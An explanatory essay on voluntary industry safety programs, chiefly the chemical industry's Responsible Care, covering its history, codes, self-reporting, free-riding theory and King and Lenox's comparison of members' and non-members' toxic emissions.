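# Voluntary industry safety programs and free-riding by their members

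## How voluntary safety programs work, and how Responsible Care began

In a voluntary program, firms make safety or environmental promises that no law requires. They agree to follow common rules, and in return may present themselves to customers, neighbours and officials as members. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which chemical companies in Canada started in 1985 and the main US chemical industry trade association adopted a few years later. That trade association, here called "the association", was the Chemical Manufacturers Association until 2000 and is now the American Chemistry Council. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models have made similar pledges about testing and safeguards. The chemical industry has more than three decades of experience with such programs.

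Advocates of voluntary safety programs reasonably argue that people who work in an industry know its hazards in detail, can write practical rules quickly and cheaply, and can agree to do more than the law requires. The Australian law professor Neil Gunningham summarises this case in *Policing Pollution* (1994). But a firm gains a good reputation by joining a program, while safety depends on the work it does afterwards, which outsiders can see much less easily.

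### Three kinds of program

Programs differ in who writes the rules, and this tends to affect both what firms promise and who checks on them.

Responsible Care is an industry program, in which a trade association writes rules for its own members. Such codes are rare. In *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), Jennifer Nash counted about seven national trade associations in the United States, out of thousands, that had written environmental codes. Most were in industries that the public regarded as unsafe or untrustworthy. Trade associations are poorly placed to enforce their rules because they depend on members' dues, and a member who dislikes the rules can leave.

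Governments can also run voluntary programs. Under the 33/50 program, which ended in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. Participants promised to reduce releases, an outcome the agency could track in the Toxics Release Inventory, the public record of toxic emissions that US plants have had to report since 1987.

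ISO 14001 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It describes how a firm should manage its environmental affairs (a written policy, assigned duties, internal audits) but sets no emission limits. A firm that wants the certificate hires an outside auditor. Certification is not always voluntary in practice. Nash notes that Ford and General Motors announced in 1999 that they would require it of their direct suppliers.

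### From Canada to the United States

According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), the Canadian program began in 1979 as a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions by the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association. The larger firms changed their minds partly because of opinion research. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured what people thought of it at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow in particular, while those further away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry. A company could therefore run its plants very well and still have its reputation damaged by a competitor's accident.

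Some companies nevertheless hesitated to sign because their lawyers worried that, after an accident, a judge might treat the statement as the standard of care the company should have met. In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Gunningham puts the death toll at 3,000 or more, while the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada* gives an estimate of 8,000 within two weeks. According to the same history, 96% of the Canadian association's members had already signed, and its board voted unanimously at a special meeting after the disaster to make the commitment compulsory. The companies wanted public trust, but according to Moffet and colleagues, they also hoped to forestall stricter regulation of the kind they saw spreading in the United States.

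American firms had the same problem. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. These are the Chemical Manufacturers Association's own figures, which the business-school researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox reproduce in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the first large study of the program. The association set up a board committee on public perception in the autumn of 1987 because industry leaders believed the public's view of them had reached an all-time low, according to its *Expanded Public Outreach Program on Responsible Care* (1990). The Canadians presented their idea to the Americans in 1988.

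Sources disagree about when Responsible Care began in the United States. King and Lenox say that members ratified the program in October 1989, and much of the research literature uses that date. According to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1990-1991 Directory* (1990), the board approved the program in September 1988, and the members changed the bylaws on 30 October 1988 to make participation a condition of membership. The discrepancy has little effect on King and Lenox's comparison because they count participation from 1990.

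The directory also describes the program's purpose openly, citing public concerns, "whether real or perceived", that affect the industry directly. The Environmental Working Group, a US advocacy organisation, later charged that the association had test-marketed every aspect of the 1990 public launch and had stressed a commitment to better performance because polls and focus groups showed that this message worked best. That may well be right, but it proves less than the group suggests, because a company can advertise an improvement and also make it.

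### What members promised

Each member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association signed the ten guiding principles of Responsible Care. These are broad commitments, such as responding to community concerns, giving health, safety and the environment priority in planning, reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public, and helping to clean up the results of past disposal. The association set out the details in six codes, introduced over several years, which contain 106 management practices in total.

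| Code | Practices | An example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Community Awareness and Emergency Response | 19 | Test the written emergency plan at least once a year |
| Pollution Prevention | 14 | Keep a quantitative inventory of wastes and releases at each plant |
| Process Safety | 22 | Investigate every incident that caused, or could have caused, a fire or explosion |
| Distribution | 21 | Review the safety record of the carriers that transport chemicals |
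| Employee Health and Safety | 18 | Assess workers' exposure to hazardous substances |
| Product Stewardship | 12 | Work with customers who misuse a product and, if that fails, consider ending sales |

Nearly all of these are procedures. They call for a plan, a training course, a review or an inventory, and leave the resulting level of safety or pollution to the firm. For example, the sixth practice in the pollution-prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", preferably at the source, then by recycling, then by treatment, but it set no amount or date. King and Lenox point out that one firm could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices, another by phasing out a particular solvent, and a third by redesigning its production process. All three could truthfully report that they had put the practice in place.

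The code did require members to measure their releases plant by plant, update the figures every year, set priorities in light of the health risks, and discuss the results with employees and neighbours. A firm that did all this in good faith would probably find things worth fixing. But the bylaws required only "good-faith efforts", and the code allowed for emissions to rise in a given year because of higher production or new operations.

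Firms used the latitude in very different ways. Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld (1999), in *Industry codes as agents of change*, studied how 16 mid-sized companies put the program into practice. According to Nash's later summary, some companies had done little more than write down what they already did, and some used the program mainly to advertise a good record. Others brought product managers and designers into the work, or described it as a whole new way of thinking. At almost every company, employees had more to do with local communities, and the company demanded much more of its distributors. The codes therefore did change how firms dealt with outsiders, who could observe their behaviour. The sample was small and the interviews relied on what managers chose to say, but one would expect rules of this type to produce such differences between firms.

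### How the association checked

Each year, every company graded its own progress on each practice in a report signed by its chief executive. Nash writes that the association at first set no deadline, and that only the consultant it had hired to add up the answers knew how any individual firm was doing. In 1996 the board set the end of 1999 as the deadline for full implementation and decided to give one of its committees the names of companies that were behind. Members did not begin to publish individual results until 2007, according to the American Chemistry Council.

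Even an honest report showed only whether a company had adopted the practices, not how much it emitted or how often it had accidents. Gunningham quotes Jon Holtzman, an association vice-president, who acknowledged that the reports could not be used to compare one company with another.

The other check was peer pressure. Senior executives met in regional groups to review their progress on the codes and identify firms that needed help. King and Lenox report that the association considered embarrassment in front of other chief executives its most effective means of pressure. The association could in principle also revoke the membership of a firm that persistently ignored the program, but by the time of their study, about a decade after the program began, it had never expelled a firm for failing to meet the requirements. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron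 fist". The lack of expulsions slightly understates the pressure, since Nash mentions reports that some firms resigned when the association pushed them to do more. In Canada, Moffet and colleagues found one company that the association had asked to leave because it would not carry out the public-outreach requirements.

### The case for a gentle design

There were real reasons to avoid harsh penalties. Antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may jointly impose on one another. Canadian program officials also told Moffet and colleagues that expulsion posed a dilemma. If a violator stays, the program loses credibility, but if it is expelled, the other members lose their leverage over a company whose accidents will still damage the whole industry's reputation. What Dow Canada had learned about public opinion made this a genuine concern.

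Supporters also saw the program as a way to teach companies. They believed that many poor performers lacked knowledge more than good will, and would learn more from workshops and better-run competitors than from fines. Loose wording fits this philosophy. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Commitments* (2024) still describes its codes as "deliberately open to interpretation", so that companies will think harder about what they owe the public, and adds that a reading of little or no value to the company and society misses the spirit of the codes. This is a sensible instruction for a company that wants to comply, but it does very little to constrain one that doesn't.

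### Early critics and the problem of free-riding

The association's president, Robert Roland, had told the public, "We are asking everyone to track us." The U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, tried to do so in *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998). Its staff and volunteers telephoned 187 plants of member companies in 25 states and asked seven basic questions about the chemicals there. At 39% of the plants, they never reached anyone who could answer, despite repeated attempts. At 22%, they got answers to all seven questions. The group had picked the members' plants with the largest toxic releases in each state and called no plants of non-members, so the survey cannot show whether membership made firms more or less open. It does fairly test whether these plants followed the first of the ten principles, openness to the community. LaPlante also objected that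 outsiders could not reliably verify any single company's compliance, and that the association was lobbying against laws that would have made companies disclose more about the chemicals they used.

Gunningham's criticism, made four years earlier, was more fundamental because it applied even if the industry's leaders acted in good faith. Gunningham thought the large multinationals were sincere, since their reputations were at stake and a chemical disaster is hard to hide. The problem was the smaller firms, which often had the worst plants, the least money and no public profile to protect. As long as companies assessed their own performance, some would be tempted to inflate the results. Firms that did the work would then carry costs that their rivals avoided. Even a company willing to pay its fair share might hold back without assurance that the others were paying theirs.

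Free-riding means sharing in a benefit that others provide while contributing less than one's own part. The benefit here is a shared reputation, the public's trust in the whole industry, which any one firm's conduct can raise or damage. King and Lenox distinguish two ways free-riding can undermine a program. Adverse selection occurs when a program attracts mainly poor performers, because they gain most from its good name. Moral hazard occurs when a firm reduces its effort after joining, because outsiders cannot see or punish the reduction.

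A solvent maker with old, leaking plants might join a voluntary safety program so that it can cite its membership when neighbours and inspectors ask awkward questions. A cleaner competitor has less need to do this, so if many firms join for this reason, the program has an adverse selection problem. Moral hazard arises if the solvent maker then cancels a planned vapour-recovery unit because complaints have died down and its annual form will look the same with or without the unit. Either problem can occur without the other, since a program could fill up with dirty firms that all work hard to improve, or with clean firms that gradually let their standards slip.

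Firms outside a program can free-ride as well. In Australia, Gunningham reports, an association of smaller specialty manufacturers withdrew from Responsible Care, partly because of the cost. If the remaining companies restored public trust, the firms that left would benefit without contributing, and if one of those firms had a serious accident, the members would share the blame. But these outsiders have broken no promise and cannot use the program's name. A member that neglects its duties benefits just as much from the industry's reputation and also gets credit for belonging to the program.

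A program can use audits and the threat of expulsion against members that neglect their obligations, but not against firms that never joined. Members can, however, put some pressure on outsiders they trade with. The codes called for chemical manufacturers to review the companies that handled their products, so US chemical distributors faced audits from one supplier after another. The distributors' trade association launched its own code in 1991, later made outside verification compulsory, and, according to Nash, expelled nine companies that refused an on-site review.

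## Why a member can gain by doing less than it promised

Investors, like the public, seem to hold one chemical company's accident against the others. According to Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, the shares of other chemical firms fell along with Union Carbide's after the Bhopal disaster. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm a US chemical accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis, then shrank once the industry formed a body to regulate itself.

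If a firm pays for safer tanks and public trust rises as a result, competitors that spent nothing also gain. The economist Mancur Olson explains in the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) that in a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever it does for the group, while in a group of a million, each gets a millionth.

Suppose that a year of proper safety work costs one firm 10 and improves the industry's reputation, and that this improvement is worth 20 in total, split equally among the industry's ten firms. (These numbers, and those in the next few paragraphs, are invented.) The industry as a whole gains more than the work costs, but the firm that pays the 10 gets back only 2, and the other 18 goes to its competitors.

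### When the effort pays

If reputation were the only consideration, none of the ten firms would do the work. But a firm that neglects safety also has trouble with outsiders. Neighbours oppose its permits, campaigners organise boycotts and inspectors visit more often. The program may also punish members that it catches. A firm that weighs all this makes the effort if

b + s + pF ≥ c

where

- b is the firm's own share of the reputational gain from its effort,
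- s is the cost that outside pressure puts on a firm that slackens,
- p is the chance that the program catches a slackening member,
- F is the penalty if it does, and
- c is the cost of the effort.

With b = 2 and c = 10, as above, and no penalty, the left side comes to 11 if outside pressure would cost a slack firm 9, so the firm does the work. If the firm then joins a program, and its membership reassures neighbours and officials so much that outside pressure would cost it only 4 if it slackened, the left side drops to 6. The firm stops doing the work, although its plant, costs and managers have not changed. A penalty of 40 with a 10% chance of detection would add 4 and bring the total back to 10, which is just enough for the firm to do the work.

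A shield effect is a fall in pressure that comes from membership rather than from better conduct. The argument depends on this effect, because the firm would keep doing the promised work if the pressure stayed at 9. Evidence is needed to show whether outsiders actually ease off.

Dirty firms might also be keener to join. Outside the program, the firm in the example does the work at a net cost of 8 (it pays 10 and gets back 2). As a slack member, it bears only the remaining cost of outside pressure, which is 4, so joining saves it 4 a year. A cleaner competitor that needs to spend only 3 to meet the standard would do the work whether or not it joined, so the shield is worth nothing to it. If dues were 1 a year, the dirty firm would have a reason to join, but the clean one would need some other reason, such as the association's lobbying. A shield effect can therefore produce both adverse selection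 and moral hazard.

A program cannot easily impose a penalty as large as 40, because of antitrust law and because, as Lenox points out, a firm can avoid any punishment by leaving. Expelling a member achieves very little in the example. The expelled firm faces the old pressure of 9, goes back to doing the work, and bears the same net cost of 8 as it would have as an honest member. It also keeps whatever it saved before it was expelled. Expulsion deters a firm only if the firm loses more than the shield, for instance because customers insist on membership, or because news of the expulsion brings more pressure than a firm that never joined would face.

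### Firms that do the work anyway

A very large firm may keep its promise without pressure or penalties. If one company had 60% of the industry's business, its share of the reputational gain would be 12, which is more than the 10 it spends. Olson argues that the party that most wants a shared benefit will often provide some of it alone. Smaller parties then get the same benefit without contributing and have no reason to add to it, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

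King and Lenox argue that Du Pont depended so heavily on the industry's reputation that it made sense to join Responsible Care whatever other firms did. They think such a company might even share its technology with dirtier competitors if it gained more from a cleaner industry than from keeping the technology secret. What a firm has at stake depends on how the public sees it as well as on its size. A company with a famous name, such as Clorox, has more to lose than an obscure one, while General Electric made a lot of chemicals but few people thought of it as a chemical company.

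Olson's argument doesn't fit chemical safety perfectly. A rich farmer who pays for successful lobbying can win a tariff that helps every farmer, but Du Pont cannot make a competitor's plant safe by spending more on its own plants. Gunningham quotes Richard Warburton, the chief executive of Du Pont in Australia, who told the industry that in terms of safety "we are only as strong as our weakest link". On that view, a large firm has strong reason to promote a program and help other members improve, but it cannot make up for their neglect by working harder itself.

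Several firms can also make the cuts for a whole industry. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model a regulator who threatens to tax an industry's pollution unless its firms bring their total emissions down to a target. Their simplest example has two identical firms. Each earns $100 if it emits 10 units, and cutting *n* units costs it $*n*². The regulator will impose a tax of $4 a unit unless the firms reduce their total emissions from 20 units to 16. The firms' profits are as follows, with Firm 1's listed first.

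| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If both firms take part, each cuts 2 units and earns 96. If only one does, it has to cut 4 units and earns 84, while the other carries on as before and earns 100. If neither does, the tax leaves each with 64. The only stable outcome is for exactly one firm to take part. That firm would rather be in its competitor's position, but if it quit, the tax would reduce its profit from 84 to 64. The competitor won't join, because joining would reduce its profit from 100 to 96.

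With more firms, the ones that take part form the smallest group for which meeting the target is no worse than paying the tax. Each knows that the deal would collapse if it left. They meet the target, but at a higher total cost than necessary, because a few firms make deep, expensive cuts while the rest make none. The deal can also fail. If the regulator in the two-firm example wanted a total of 12 units, a firm that met the target alone would earn 36, the same as under the tax, so it would also be stable for neither firm to take part.

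Free-riding need not ruin a voluntary program. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found a good deal of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms when trade associations made the agreements. The agency thought this might do little harm to the environmental results but could make the agreements unstable.

However, the free riders in the model openly stay out of the agreement rather than join and quietly break a promise. The regulator in the model can also measure total emissions, and the tax follows automatically if the firms miss the target. Responsible Care's pollution-prevention code set no amount or date, so no member could expect its own shortfall to make the group miss a target, and each had much less reason to think that the outcome depended on its own effort.

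Lenox sorts firms by whether they join a program and whether they do the work it requires. "Leaders" do both, "laggards" join without doing the work, "loners" do the work without joining, and "free riders" do neither. The term "free rider" usually covers laggards too. Laggards rely on leaders because membership reassures the public only as long as companies such as Dow and Du Pont do the work.

### How a common label hides differences

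George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why owners may withdraw good products from sale when buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad car, or "lemon", but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars cannot get what their cars are worth, so they tend to keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

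In Akerlof's numerical example, the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The average car for sale is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. The same problem arises at any other price, so nobody sells a car, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

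Membership of a safety program can have a similar effect. Neighbours and customers who cannot inspect a plant judge each member by their opinion of members in general. A conscientious firm pays the full cost of its work but gets only as much credit as the average member, which is another reason for b to be small.

King and Lenox add that a common code can make it harder for outsiders to tell firms apart. Without one, firms would respond to public criticism in different ways, and people could learn from the differences. Once all of them have signed the same principles, they look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". After an accident, a member can also cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. Lawyers for some Canadian companies had feared that signing would instead make the companies more liable. Both could be right, because the code's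 effect on liability may depend on whether a company has its paperwork in order.

The owner of a good used car can simply keep it, but a good chemical company that leaves its trade association still suffers from the industry's reputation and also loses the association's services. It may well stay and do less. Lenox doubts that publishing the company's own safety record would help much. Outsiders can't interpret one company's figures without comparable figures from its competitors, and activists may target the company because it has given them something to examine. The Toxics Release Inventory does provide comparable figures for toxic emissions, so members probably find it harder to hide poor performance on emissions than, say, a badly maintained pressure valve.

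### How a program might work without penalties

Other scholars think a program can change how firms behave even if it never punishes anyone. According to King and Lenox, these scholars argue that executives can shame one another and that firms can adopt new norms and share know-how.

Shaming within the industry punishes members that do less than they promised, and could make up for outside pressure that membership has removed. If embarrassment in front of other chief executives were as bad for the firm in the earlier example as losing 4, the firm would go back to doing the work, even without a formal penalty.

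The US nuclear industry probably offers the best evidence that shaming can work. Gunningham describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of the companies that run nuclear plants, inspects each plant for two weeks about every 18 months. It shares the results with its other members, and at a three-day meeting each year the chief executives put pressure on those with the worst safety records. But the executives are responding to inspectors' findings, whereas Responsible Care relied on companies' reports about themselves. The nuclear association can also do more than embarrass its members. According to King and Lenox, it has twice given its own assessment to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Gunningham doubts that shaming would have much effect on small chemical firms with no public image to protect.

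New norms might reduce the need for pressure of any kind, because they change what managers want. Under the Responsible Care codes, for example, companies were expected to look after a product throughout its life, when many had thought their responsibility ended at the factory fence. A manager who comes to accept this wider responsibility will do some of the work without being pushed.

Many managers may also be less selfish than the simple condition assumes. Willing firms may hold back because they do not trust the others, which Gunningham calls an "assurance problem". If that is the main difficulty, a program mostly needs to provide trustworthy information about what other members are doing. Penalties would still be useful, partly because they reassure willing firms. A program in which companies grade themselves provides little reassurance.

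Shared know-how lowers the cost of the effort. If advice from a better-run competitor reduced c from 10 to 6, the firm in the example would make the effort even with its shield in place and no penalty. King and Lenox note that one saving may lead to more, because a plant that has cut some of its waste can more easily see and understand the rest.

Many improvements of this kind must exist, but they probably don't add up to everything the codes called for. Gunningham cites a 1991 survey of safety directors and chief executives at 98 large US corporations. When asked what kept their companies from doing better on health, safety and the environment, 53% named the emphasis on short-term profit, the most common answer. In a 1992 survey, chemical executives generally believed that Responsible Care would help their companies succeed, but that spending on safety and the environment would not help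 profits.

### Slackening without bad faith

A firm can do less than it promised without anyone deciding to cheat, because the employees who would have to keep the promise may not know about it. King and Lenox allow for either "conscious deception or naivete". Chief executives signed the principles of Responsible Care, but Gunningham thought that perhaps a majority of the industry's employees, including middle managers, had never heard of the program or barely knew what it involved.

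A member's safety effort can also fade through ordinary budgeting. Once neighbours stop complaining, an engineer's request for better pollution controls may lose out to a project that raises output, even while everyone involved sincerely believes the company takes safety seriously. Gunningham quotes an industry observer who expected struggling companies to treat voluntary measures as "dispensable extravagances" and thought firms might abandon them as managers changed or pressure faded.

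Ignorance and weak incentives need different remedies. Training would help a manager who doesn't know what the codes require, but it would do little for one who knows the codes and has no money to carry them out.

### What each side predicts

These two views of voluntary programs lead to different predictions. King and Lenox stated most of these predictions as hypotheses and then tested them on emissions data.

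| | If free-riding prevails | If shaming, norms and know-how are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Large, well-known firms with the most at stake, and dirty firms that want protection | The same large firms, and dirty firms that have the most to learn |
| How members perform | They improve more slowly than non-members | They improve faster than non-members |
| The worst performers among members | They have little reason to improve once membership protects them | They improve most, because peers press them hardest and easy improvements remain |
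| The industry as a whole | No particular reason to improve faster | It improves faster after the program starts, as good practice spreads |

A dirty firm might join to free-ride, or because it has old plants and sincerely wants help. A finding that dirty firms joined would therefore fit the free-riding account but wouldn't prove it. Firms' behavior after joining is more informative.

The prediction about the worst performers is less certain than it looks in the table. King and Lenox mention an earlier study of 16 facilities in which Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental program. If that is typical, the better members could learn a great deal from a program while the worst ones change little.

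Comparing members with non-members can understate or overstate a program's effect. Members' checks on their suppliers and customers might improve non-members too, so a successful program could leave no gap between the groups. If members start out dirtier, they probably have more cheap improvements left to make, and might improve faster even if the program did nothing. In that case, slower improvement among members would be more striking than faster improvement.

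## The first large comparison of members and non-members

Early research on Responsible Care relied mostly on interviews with managers. These could show how companies used the codes, but not whether members polluted less than other firms. In a 2000 study, King and Lenox compared the emissions of members and non-members to see whether members improved more slowly, as would be expected if they were free-riding, or faster.

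The data came from plants' reports to the Toxics Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996, which included a few years before the program began. A plant had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or used more than 10,000 pounds of one. The final sample had 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members made up less than a tenth of the firms in a typical year, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

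### How they measured pollution

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because simply adding up the pounds each firm released would have been misleading. The chemicals in the inventory range from phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, to methanol and food colouring. The weights came from the amounts at which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires companies to report an accidental spill. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, which is fairly harmless. Each chemical's weight was one divided by its threshold, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

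Plants also differ in size and in what they make. For each sub-industry (industrial gases, for example) and each year, the researchers estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit:

expected emissions = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, based on its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are numbers chosen to fit the data for that sub-industry and year. A plant's "relative emissions" are its actual emissions minus its expected emissions, measured in standard deviations. If a paint factory with 200 workers were expected to emit 50 weighted units but emitted 80, its score would be positive, meaning that it was dirty for a paint factory of its size. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

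A firm does not score worse under this method just because its industry pollutes heavily. King and Lenox used a separate measure for industry pollution, based on the emissions per employee of the sub-industries in which each firm operated.

The toxicity weights and the plant sizes were both rough. *Improving Environmental Performance Assessment* (Toffel and Marshall, 2004) points out that the spill limits take only five values, although the toxicity of the chemicals varies more than a millionfold. Each chemical also has the same limit whether it goes into air or water, so the weight for an air pollutant may reflect its danger to fish. King and Lenox also tried weights from Purdue University and report that their findings did not change.

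They had employee numbers for each plant in 1996 and estimated most earlier figures from the changes in production that plants reported. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider those production figures noisy at best. A plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form. If such mistakes were equally common among members and non-members, they would probably hide a real difference more often than create a false one.

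### Who belonged to the program

In 1990, members were larger than non-members, did more of their business in chemicals and were better known. (King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students at New York University whether they recognised its name or brands.) Members also emitted more than expected for the size and type of their plants and operated in dirtier sub-industries. All five differences were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences so large.

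Members differed from non-members more in their size and in how dirty their sub-industries were than in their relative emissions. The published estimates imply that if a firm had a 10% chance of being a member, an otherwise identical firm whose relative emissions were one standard deviation higher would have had a chance of about 14%. The chance would have been about 22% if the second firm instead operated in sub-industries that were one standard deviation dirtier, and about the same if it were instead one standard deviation larger.

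This is some evidence of adverse selection, but the 1990 figures are a poor test of it. Most of these firms did not choose Responsible Care separately from the association, which traces its origins to 1872 and made the program a condition of membership for existing members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger count 126 member firms in a similar sample in 1988. A firm that joined decades earlier for the lobbying cannot have been attracted by the reputation of a program that did not yet exist.

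Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. Their emissions were also high for the size and type of their plants, but the estimated difference from non-members was about half as large as in 1990 (0.128 versus 0.237). Firms that left during those years were also dirtier than non-members (0.198). King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join, or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. The association seems to have kept attracting the same kinds of firms. Lenox later added that a few of the larger joiners were relatively clean, although joiners were dirtier in general.

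### Improvement relative to the rest of the industry

To see how firms behaved once they were members, King and Lenox first examined yearly changes in relative emissions between 1990 and 1996, adjusting for a firm's size, visibility, focus on chemicals, type of business and current relative emissions. Members improved by 0.045 standard deviations a year less than comparable non-members. When the researchers compared individual plants instead of whole firms, the difference was 0.021. Both results were statistically significant, but neither was large, since a firm's score typically rose or fell by about 0.4 in a year.

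The result also depends on the adjustments. Without them, membership and improvement were almost uncorrelated (−0.004). But firms with high relative emissions usually improved faster than others, and members had higher relative emissions on average, so one would have expected members to improve faster than non-members. They improved at about the same rate, which appears as a shortfall once the comparison adjusts for their starting point.

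Some of the shortfall could come from how the government categorizes products. A plant that looks dirty for its size because of an accidental release will probably look much better the next year. But a plant may also look dirty because it makes an unusually dirty product that is grouped with cleaner ones, and it will look just as dirty every year. If members owned more plants of this second kind, they would seem to improve less than non-members even if they worked just as hard.

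King and Lenox knew that their categories might miss such differences, so they also used a fixed-effects model, which removes differences that stay constant by comparing each firm or plant with itself over time. Neither result was statistically significant in this model. The estimate for plants shrank to −0.009. The estimate for firms grew to −0.070, but it was imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.15 to slightly above zero.

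These results do not show that membership made no difference. A fixed-effects model can estimate the effect of membership only from firms whose membership changed, and few firms joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this criticism and add that self-selection could have biased the main results in either direction. The program would look worse than it is if firms joined because they found it hard to cut pollution and wanted help, and better than it is if the firms that joined were going to cut pollution anyway. Later researchers tried to correct for self-selection.

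### Total emissions before and after 1990

The second comparison is more convincing because it includes 1987 to 1989, before the program could have had much effect. Here King and Lenox measured the yearly percentage fall in total toxicity-weighted emissions, without comparing each plant to others of its kind. They divided each fall by the average of the two years' emissions, so a drop from 110 to 90 counts as 20%, or 0.20.

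Before 1990, association members and non-members were improving at about the same rate. From 1990 onwards, non-members' yearly improvement was 0.108 higher, or about 11 percentage points. The increase for members was 0.091 smaller, which leaves 0.108 − 0.091 = 0.017, or less than 2 percentage points. The table shows this calculation for all four versions of the analysis.

| What they compared | Increase for non-members | Difference for members | Increase for members |
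|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 0.108 | −0.091 | 0.017 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | 0.119 | −0.108 | 0.011 |
| Plants | 0.131 | −0.074 | 0.057 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | 0.193 | −0.086 | 0.107 |

The difference between members and non-members was statistically significant in every version, including those with fixed effects. Fixed effects work better here than in the earlier comparison because even a firm that belonged to the association throughout has data from before and after the program began.

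King and Lenox conclude that only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their old pace. This fits the results for firms but not for plants. Improvement at members' plants also sped up, by about 6 or 11 percentage points depending on the model, roughly half as much as at non-members' plants.

Part of the reason may be that a company with a single plant counts as much as Du Pont in the comparison of firms, while companies with many plants count for more in the comparison of plants. Perhaps the members with many plants sped up and the smaller ones did not. This would fit Olson's argument that the largest members of a group have the most reason to contribute, but King and Lenox did not test this explanation.

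The weakest part of this comparison is the period before the program, which is short and dates from when the inventory was new. Toffel and Marshall note that changes in the EPA's instructions to companies accounted for a significant part of the reductions reported in the early years. Most members were large, and large companies with specialist staff may have responded to new instructions differently from small ones.

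King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because campaigners and neighbours turned their attention to firms outside the program. If so, the public benefited from the program even though members' own improvement did not speed up. But King and Lenox had no data on what campaigners or neighbours did. Non-members could also have improved because members checked on their suppliers and customers, or for reasons unrelated to the program.

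### How strong the evidence is

King and Lenox were fairly cautious about their results. They described the prediction that members would improve faster as "not supported" and the prediction that they would improve more slowly as "weakly supported". In 2003, Lenox still called the evidence for slower improvement weak.

Both researchers sounded more certain in less academic settings than in their paper, whose wording is a better guide to the findings. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the findings were "a black eye for the chemical industry". The Chronicle reported in 2002 that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that members had performed worse than other firms and had reduced their toxic emissions more slowly, but he didn't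 mention that the evidence for the second claim was weak.

In the versions of the analysis without fixed effects, membership and the other factors explain less than 7% of the variation in firms' yearly improvement. King and Lenox think this is partly because emissions tend to fall in steps. When a company installs a scrubber or a new production process, its emissions drop and then hardly change for several years. The average difference between members and non-members can still be real, but knowing only that a firm was a member would give almost no help in predicting how quickly it would improve.

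The accuracy of the emissions reports is a more serious problem. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, according to the EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting and the 1997 Public Data Release*. Toffel and Marshall report that when the agency checked 60 plants in three industries, it found errors of up to 40%. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the two did not always match when companies reported large falls in emissions. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained in *More Reliable Source Reduction Data Needed* (1994) that the EPA could not tell whether a reported reduction in waste came from better environmental performance, a change in production or a new method of estimating.

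Errors like these would matter most if members and non-members reported differently. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more carefully or more accurately, and so may have looked dirtier. If members overstated their emissions in 1990, they may also have had less room for easy cuts than they appeared to. A fixed-effects model would correct for a difference in reporting that stayed the same over time.

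But Responsible Care may itself have changed how members reported. The pollution-prevention code required yearly measurements, and a conscientious member might have found leaks that it had previously missed and added them to its reports. It would then have seemed to improve more slowly because it had followed the code. Other members may have under-reported, since a firm that joined mainly for its reputation had a reason to report low figures. The inventory alone doesn't show which was more common.

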